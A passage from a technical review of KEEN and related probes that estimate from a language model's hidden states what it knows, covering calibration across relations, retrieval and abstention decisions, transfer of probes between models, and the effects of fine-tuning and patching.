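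They chose latents and trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD examples, then applied both to other datasets. On SQuAD itself, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. Elsewhere, results varied widely for both:

- On equations with or without an undefined variable, several latents and the probe did well at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20.
- On a second set of short passages, a few latents matched the probe.
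- On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the latents did badly.
- On questions about celebrities, a few latents did fairly well and the probe did badly.

The celebrity questions are the closest to KEEN's task. Each prompt mentions an article about an actor, either a real one such as Gerard Butler or an unknown name such as Tania Scott, and asks whether the model knows the person's age. The prompt doesn't give the age, so the model has to recall it. A probe trained on SQuAD to detect whether a passage contains an answer had little success on these questions. The model's hidden states apparently represent finding an answer in a text differently from recalling a fact, at least along the direction the probe learned from SQuAD.

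Heindrich and colleagues also found latents at layer 20 that worked well for celebrities, equations and yes-or-no questions, but training on SQuAD did not select them. Combining several latents improved the results on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere. Good latents may therefore not be identifiable from the training data. A developer could look for them using graded examples of the new kind, but could just as well train a probe on those examples, so these results give no reason to prefer latents for transfer.

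### Calibration across relations

The trouble with cutoffs raises the question of whether a given level of confidence means the same thing for every relation. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026), which covers 7,731 facts in 60 relations, comes close to answering this. It measures confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. For each fact, the model assigns a probability to several complete statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and the same sentence with Iran. The model's confidence is the most probable statement's share of the total probability.

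Most models were overconfident. For Gemma 7B, confidence differed from accuracy by 0.077 on average. Averaging the chosen answer's confidence over five wordings, counting it as zero for any wording that led to a different answer, reduced the gap to 0.042. For the much smaller OPT 125M, the same method reduced the gap from 0.299 to 0.116.

The results pool all the relations, which can hide large errors on individual ones. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.8 on questions about citizenship and 0.4 on questions about mothers, and a probe gives each group an average score of 0.6. With equal numbers of each, the scores look perfectly calibrated because overall accuracy is also 0.6, but on average they are 20 points too low for citizenship and 20 points too high for mothers.

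Kissling and colleagues found that one property of a relation, its number of possible answers, affects calibration. Questions in 46 of the relations had 6.5 candidate answers on average, and those in the other 14 had 60. In tests with subsets of the 60, models with fewer than a billion parameters became better calibrated as the number of candidates grew. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding candidates at first made calibration worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence, but calibration error leveled off after 15 to 20 candidates. A cutoff chosen on questions with few plausible answers may therefore be too high or too low for questions with many, depending on the model.

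### Deciding when to look something up

A system that can search for a passage before answering has to decide whether the search is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, q the chance that it answers correctly with a retrieved passage, and c the cost of a search, measured in correct answers. Searching pays if

p < q − c

If q is 0.8 and c is 0.1, the system should search whenever p is below 0.7. Napoleon's score is 0.6, so the system searches for all ten questions. It gets eight right on average, and subtracting 1 for the searches leaves a net value of 7, compared with 6 if it never searches. A perfect question-level probe would search only for the four questions the model can't answer. It would get 6 + 4 × 0.8 = 9.2 right on average, and subtracting 0.4 for the searches leaves a net value of 8.8. The entity-level score therefore gains 1 of the possible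 2.8 points over never searching, because it also triggers searches for the six questions the model would have answered correctly anyway.

An actual score is also uncertain. On the earlier estimates for Pythia 12B, the model's true accuracy on an entity typically differs from a well-calibrated KEEN score by about 0.15 (one standard deviation). With a score of 0.6, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the true accuracy is above 0.7, in which case the system should not have searched. Such mistakes lose little value when the true accuracy is just above the cutoff. Using the wrong cutoff for a whole relation loses more. In the example of citizenship and mothers, the system would search for both, which would reduce the net value of each citizenship question from 0.8 to 0.7.

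Grading the model's answers to about 100 questions from a new relation would largely fix this. It estimates the model's average accuracy on the relation with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is enough to move the cutoff to roughly the right place.

Even a perfect estimate of p would not be enough to decide whether to search. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) reports the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six question sets when it never searches and when it always searches.

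| Questions | Never searching | Always searching |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% |

On TriviaQA, searching made the model lose more right answers than it gained. On MuSiQue, the model knows few of the answers, so an accurate knowledge probe would trigger a search almost every time. But searching doesn't help there, probably because the questions need several facts and one search rarely finds them all. AdaptiveRAG, a system that decides how often to search, averaged 3.63 searches per question on MuSiQue and scored 14.0%. On TriviaQA, it averaged about one search for every two questions and scored 62.8%, slightly below the score without any searching.

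*Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) therefore predicts the gain, q − p, instead of p alone. Its "Internal Prober" runs the model once on the question and once on the question with a retrieved passage, then estimates the quality of both answers from the final hidden states before the model writes anything. This avoids generating two answers, but the passage must be retrieved first. The method also retrains part of the model to make the hidden states more useful, so we cannot infer from its results how well a probe would work on an unchanged model.

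Other systems use different signals. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) uses a training-free method that lets the model write the first few tokens of an answer and searches if their probabilities indicate too much uncertainty. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) trains a probe to detect whether the model has correctly assessed its need for a tool such as a calculator. Some of the uncertainty methods in *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) also use hidden states, but at least one averages them over the tokens of a finished answer.

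*Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) is closer to KEEN because its method decides whether to retrieve from the model's internal vectors for the question, before the model produces any output. It found that these vectors reflect the model's knowledge much as an entity's frequency does, so a count of the entity's mentions might work almost as well where one is available. Gottesman and Geva did not test KEEN in a retrieval system.

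A similar rule applies to declining to answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L and declining scores 0, the model should answer only when p is above L/(1 + L). With L = 3, the cutoff is 0.75, so the model would decline every question about Napoleon, giving up six correct answers to avoid four wrong ones.

Abstention can discard correct answers even with question-level confidence. Kissling and colleagues raised Gemma 7B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points by rejecting just under 30% of its answers. If its accuracy was 62% before, up to about a quarter of the rejected answers were correct.

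An entity-level score is better suited to decisions about a whole entity. A developer can compute it once for every name in a database, before anyone asks a question, and use it to choose which articles to keep available or which entities to cover in further training.

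## Does a probe work for another model, or after further training?

KEEN works on all six models for which Gottesman and Geva report results, but each model has its own probe, trained on that model's hidden states and graded answers. These results therefore don't show whether a probe trained on one model can score another. If it could, a developer would not have to ask each new model thousands of questions to train a new probe.

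### Why hidden states do not line up

A KEEN probe for LLaMA 2 7B can't be applied directly to LLaMA 2 13B, because the probe has 4,096 weights and the larger model's hidden states contain 5,120 numbers. The probe could fail even on a model whose hidden states are the same size. Each model starts its training from different random weights, so the 17th number in one model's hidden state need not correspond to the 17th number in another's.

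Suppose a model has the hidden state (2, 0) for a well-known entity and (0, 2) for an unknown one. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives them scores of 2 and 0. Another model may have the hidden state (0, 2) for the well-known entity and (2, 0) for the unknown one. The same probe then scores the unknown entity higher, although the second model separates the two just as well.

Models also differ in how accurate they are on each subject. A probe trained on a model that does well on films may learn to give a high score to anything that looks like a film. Those scores would be wrong for a model that does badly on films, even with a perfect translation between the two models' hidden states.

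KEEN's vocabulary variant could avoid the first two problems for related models. Each of its weights corresponds to a token, and LLaMA 2 7B and 13B share the same 32,000 tokens, so a probe trained on the 7B model could run unchanged on the 13B model. Gottesman and Geva do not report trying this.

### FacLens

*FacLens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a question-level probe that can be transferred between models. The probe is a small neural network that uses the middle-layer hidden state at the question's last token to predict whether the model's answer will be wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 2 7B Chat, LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral 7B and the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, with about 11,400 questions from PopQA and fewer from each of two other datasets.

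They also trained a version on the hidden state of the entity named in the question. The table gives AUROCs on PopQA for probes trained and tested on the same model.

| Model | Page views | Last entity token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 0.790 | 0.835 | 0.887 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.759 | 0.799 | 0.865 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.776 | 0.829 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.679 | 0.880 | 0.903 |

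The entity's hidden state is a better predictor than popularity here, and the scaling problem in KEEN's comparison doesn't apply because AUROC measures only ranking. But this probe doesn't use KEEN's neutral prefix, so in a question like "Who was the director of The Toy?" the hidden state at the name may also reflect the relation being asked about.

Moving the probe from LLaMA 2 to Mistral requires graded answers from LLaMA 2 only. Mistral just has to process the training questions, without answering them. Training then minimizes

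loss = errors on LLaMA 2's graded answers + distance between the two models' features

The features are the numbers that the small network computes from a hidden state. In the version that tended to work best, the distance is

‖average features for LLaMA 2 − average features for Mistral‖²

If the two averages are (2, 1) and (5, 1), the squared distance between them is 9. Training reduces this toward zero while still separating LLaMA 2's right answers from its wrong ones. If the models' hidden states differ in width, an extra linear layer first converts one width to the other.

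The probe did poorly on other models without this adaptation. Wang and colleagues report that it works well once adapted, and better when the two models are similar in size. They do not give the average loss in accuracy when the probe is applied to another model.

Matching the averages makes most sense if the two models fail about equally often. Suppose a feature were 1 for every question a model gets wrong and 0 for the rest. Its average on PopQA would equal the model's failure rate, which is 0.655 for LLaMA 3 and 0.862 for Qwen2. Forcing these averages to be equal would spoil a perfect feature. This may be one reason the method does better between models of similar size.

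Wang and colleagues argue that the adaptation works because hidden states relate to correctness in much the same way in every model. Their main evidence is that one probe trained on all four models does about as well on each as a probe trained on that model alone. This is weak evidence, because a flexible probe that can distinguish the models' hidden states can learn a separate rule for each model.

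The study also lacks a simple baseline: running LLaMA 2 on the question and using its own probe's score for Mistral. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so this baseline would probably do fairly well. Without the comparison, we can't tell how much the adapted probe gains from Mistral's own hidden states.

Reusing a probe on a new model saves only a little work for short factual questions. The PopQA training set has 2,272 questions with known answers, so it would take little work to have the new model answer them and a program grade its answers by matching text. Reuse would save more when grading takes more work, as it does for biographies.

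### Using distances to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid training anything on the new model. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and run every model on them. They then describe each new prompt x by the angles between its hidden state and those of the anchors:

r(x) = (angle to anchor 1, angle to anchor 2, …, angle to anchor 300)

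The angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 45 degrees. Swapping the two positions in each vector gives (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are also 45 degrees apart. A probe trained on these angles is therefore unaffected by such a swap. It also always has 300 inputs, whatever the width of the model. The main version joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, so the layers of two models don't have to be matched.

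The test covered six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows AUROCs for multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and from two sets of mostly academic questions.

| Questions | Two choices, same model | Two choices, transferred | Four choices, same model | Four choices, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.841 | 0.735 |
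| MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.948 | 0.933 |
| SciQ | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.979 |

The near-perfect transfer on MMLU and SciQ is less relevant to KEEN than it seems, because these probes predict which option is correct, which is the same for every model. If a model usually chooses correctly, a probe can do this partly by detecting which option the model is about to choose. Such a probe could transfer perfectly without detecting what either model doesn't know. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probes kept only 58% of their advantage over guessing when questions had two choices, and 69% when they had four.

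A test on mathematics is closer to KEEN's task, because the correct prediction depends on the model. After the first 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be right. Anchored probes reached 0.818 on the model they were trained on, compared with 0.779 for ordinary probes. Bakker and Louizos report that, on average across all their tasks, transferred probes keep at least 85% of the advantage over guessing. But transfer sometimes failed even where a probe trained on the new model worked well.

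Another approach is to learn a linear map M that turns the hidden states of model B into those of model A. A probe with weights w, trained on A, can then score B, because

w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses maps of this kind to carry over directions, one of which separates questions a model will answer correctly from those it will not. The models declined most of the questions, and these abstentions make up 68% to 92% of the failures, depending on the model. A successful transfer would therefore mostly show that models share a sign of being about to decline.

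None of these studies transfers a score for an entity. Bakker and Louizos's method would be the easiest to adapt, because the anchors could be the names of 300 entities.

### The same model after more training

A probe transfers much more easily when the second model is a further-trained version of the first, because its hidden states start out the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes on the base version of Mistral 7B to tell true statements from false ones, then applied them to the version trained to follow instructions. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version. On statements about inventors, the figures were 90.2% and 87.9%. This fits the finding that latents from Gemma 2's base model affect refusals in its chat version.

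After further training, a probe for knowledge has to keep working on the model's new hidden states. Its scores should also change if the training changes what the model knows. Gottesman and Geva tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B (training it further on a small set of texts).

They took 20 entities from the test set and collected paragraphs from each one's Wikipedia page. For each entity, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that entity's paragraphs alone, adjusting fewer than 0.5% of its parameters. They then measured the model's accuracy and computed scores with the probe they had trained before fine-tuning. For the 20 entities, accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the probe score by 0.18.

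The close match between 0.16 and 0.18 is encouraging, but both numbers are averages, so it doesn't show that the entities with the largest gains in accuracy also had the largest gains in score. Repeated training on a page also makes the name more familiar to the model, so scores would rise even if the probe detected only familiarity. A good control would be to train the model on texts that repeat the name but contain none of the facts in the questions.

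Gottesman and Geva also scored 256 entities that the fine-tuning texts were not about. The model's accuracy on these entities fell, a common side effect of fine-tuning, but the probe's scores for them stayed roughly constant. One explanation is that the model lost the facts and the probe does not detect this. Gottesman and Geva propose another, that the facts are still in the hidden states but the fine-tuned model no longer gives them in its answers.

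### Recovering lost answers by patching

To test their explanation, they took one of the fine-tuned models, trained for 100 passes over text about the biochemist Adil Shamoo, and selected 85 other entities for which the model's accuracy had fallen but the score had not. Average accuracy on these entities fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

They then used patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They ran the fine-tuned model on a question and saved the hidden states of the entity's tokens at one of layers 20 to 23, out of 32. In a second run, they replaced the entity's states at layer 30 with the saved ones, which therefore skipped the fine-tuned layers in between, and let the model finish its answer. In another version, they copied the states of all tokens into layer 30 of the original model, so that its last layers produced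 the answer.

Skipping the fine-tuned layers raised accuracy by 0.24 on average, and using the original model's last layers raised it by 0.27. Each gain is about as large as the 0.26 drop from fine-tuning. Gottesman and Geva conclude that the fine-tuned model's later layers suppress the answers, and that KEEN tracks what the hidden states contain more than what the model outputs.

The size of the recovery is doubtful because the paper counted a question as correct if patching from any one of the four layers gave the right answer. By this count, patched accuracy was about 0.48 in the first version. The average accuracy of a single layer could be anywhere from 0.12, if each question was answered correctly from only one layer, to 0.48, if all four layers succeeded on the same questions. The low end is half of what the fine-tuned model achieved without patching. Neighboring layers probably agree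 on many questions, so the average is likely well above 0.12, but the paper does not report the layers separately.

The individual results also suggest that patching can add correct answers as well as restore lost ones. Patching into the original model gave higher accuracy than the original model alone for 7 of the 18 entities the paper lists, including "Recovery" (0.67, up from 0.17) and "Beck" (0.78, up from 0.44). Some of these extra answers may come from facts that the original model stored but did not state. Others may be lucky guesses about countries, languages or genres. A fair comparison would give the original model four attempts as well.

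The constant scores of the 85 entities are not evidence in themselves, because Gottesman and Geva chose entities whose scores had not fallen. (One on their list, Maurice Le Boucher, fell from 0.32 to 0.14 anyway.) The constant average over the 256 entities is better evidence, but it has a simpler explanation. A probe that relied on an entity's popularity or type would also give constant scores, because neither changes when someone fine-tunes a model on text about Adil Shamoo.

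So the patching is fairly convincing evidence that some of the lost answers were still recoverable, but only weak evidence that the probe was measuring them. A stronger test would be to remove facts so thoroughly that patching could not restore them, and then check whether the score falls.

A probe trained before fine-tuning can overestimate the model's accuracy afterward. For the 85 entities, the probe's average score was 25 points higher than the model's accuracy. A developer who wants to know how often the model will answer correctly should therefore recalibrate or retrain the probe after each round of training.

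### Facts a model encodes but does not state

*Inside-Out* looks for such unstated knowledge in models not fine-tuned to forget anything. It collects correct and incorrect answers to each question and pairs each correct answer with each incorrect one. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The scores come either from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer. If the probe ranks the answers better than every score based on output probabilities, the model has "hidden knowledge".

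One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B strongly favored the answer "BMW", probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked the correct one higher in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

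The study used about 1,700 questions on four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. For each question, it drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe's measure of knowledge exceeded the best output-based measure by 40% on average, by 57% for Gemma 2 9B and by 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

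This result is unlikely to come from the probe scoring answers higher when the model gives them a higher probability. The probe's correct training examples were the model's first choices, and its incorrect ones were sampled more randomly, so scoring by probability would lower the score of an answer the model never writes.

*Inside-Out* makes KEEN's fine-tuning result more plausible because it shows that hidden states can support correct answers that the model fails to give. But its probe checks proposed answers, while KEEN's probe receives no answer and is trained on the model's outputs rather than its stored knowledge. To connect the two results, one could compare entities on which the model is equally accurate and check whether KEEN gives higher scores to those with more hidden knowledge.

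The difference between Gemma and Llama also matters when a probe trained on one model is used on another. If two models store the same amount of knowledge but less of it appears in the second model's answers, a probe trained on the first will give scores that are too high for the second, even if it ranks the entities well.

### Larger and newer models

The largest models that Gottesman and Geva tested have 13 billion parameters. In both families where they tested two sizes, the larger model had a slightly lower correlation, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Evidence on larger models comes from other tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted success on individual questions in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) covers open models with up to 405 billion parameters and finds their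 hidden states highly predictive of whether long texts are factual. It also uses a smaller model's hidden states to judge text that another model wrote, so the probe doesn't have to be transferred to the other model. But its probes need the finished text, so they cannot make a prediction from a name alone.

Reasoning models pose a further difficulty because they write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. For each setting, it trained a separate probe on the hidden state just before the model starts to write, to predict whether the majority of five answers to a mathematics problem would be right. The table gives the AUROCs of two probes and of a baseline that uses only the words in the problem.

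| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The paper concludes that longer reasoning makes it harder for a linear probe to predict success from the hidden state. This is plausible, since more of the outcome then depends on steps the model has not yet taken. But the baseline also falls by 0.10, so part of the decline may be because the remaining failures are harder to predict from any source.

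These AUROCs are also noisy. They are averages over three sets of problems, and one set has only 30. With high reasoning, the model solved 93.3% of those, or all but two. If the three sets count equally, a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked those two against the other 28.

The same study shows that a probe can easily pick up general difficulty. On about 3,000 competition problems, linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted how hard each problem had been for students, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.84 at every reasoning setting. The probes' correlation with the model's own success rate was lower, at 0.58 with low reasoning and 0.40 with high reasoning.

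These results may not carry over to facts about entities. Reasoning can't supply a composer's name that the model never learned, but it could help the model recall a fact that it has stored and wouldn't state immediately. In that case, accuracy would rise while the hidden state at the entity's name stayed the same, and a probe trained on answers given without reasoning would give scores that are too low.

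Graded entity scores like KEEN's have been published only for GPT-2 XL, Pythia, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, all released between 2019 and 2023. Later studies of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and other recent models either separate known from unknown names or predict the answers to single questions. No one appears to have published a test of a graded entity score on any of these newer families, on a model with more than 13 billion parameters, or on a reasoning model. Only the developers of closed commercial models could run such a test on them, because outsiders have no access to the hidden states.
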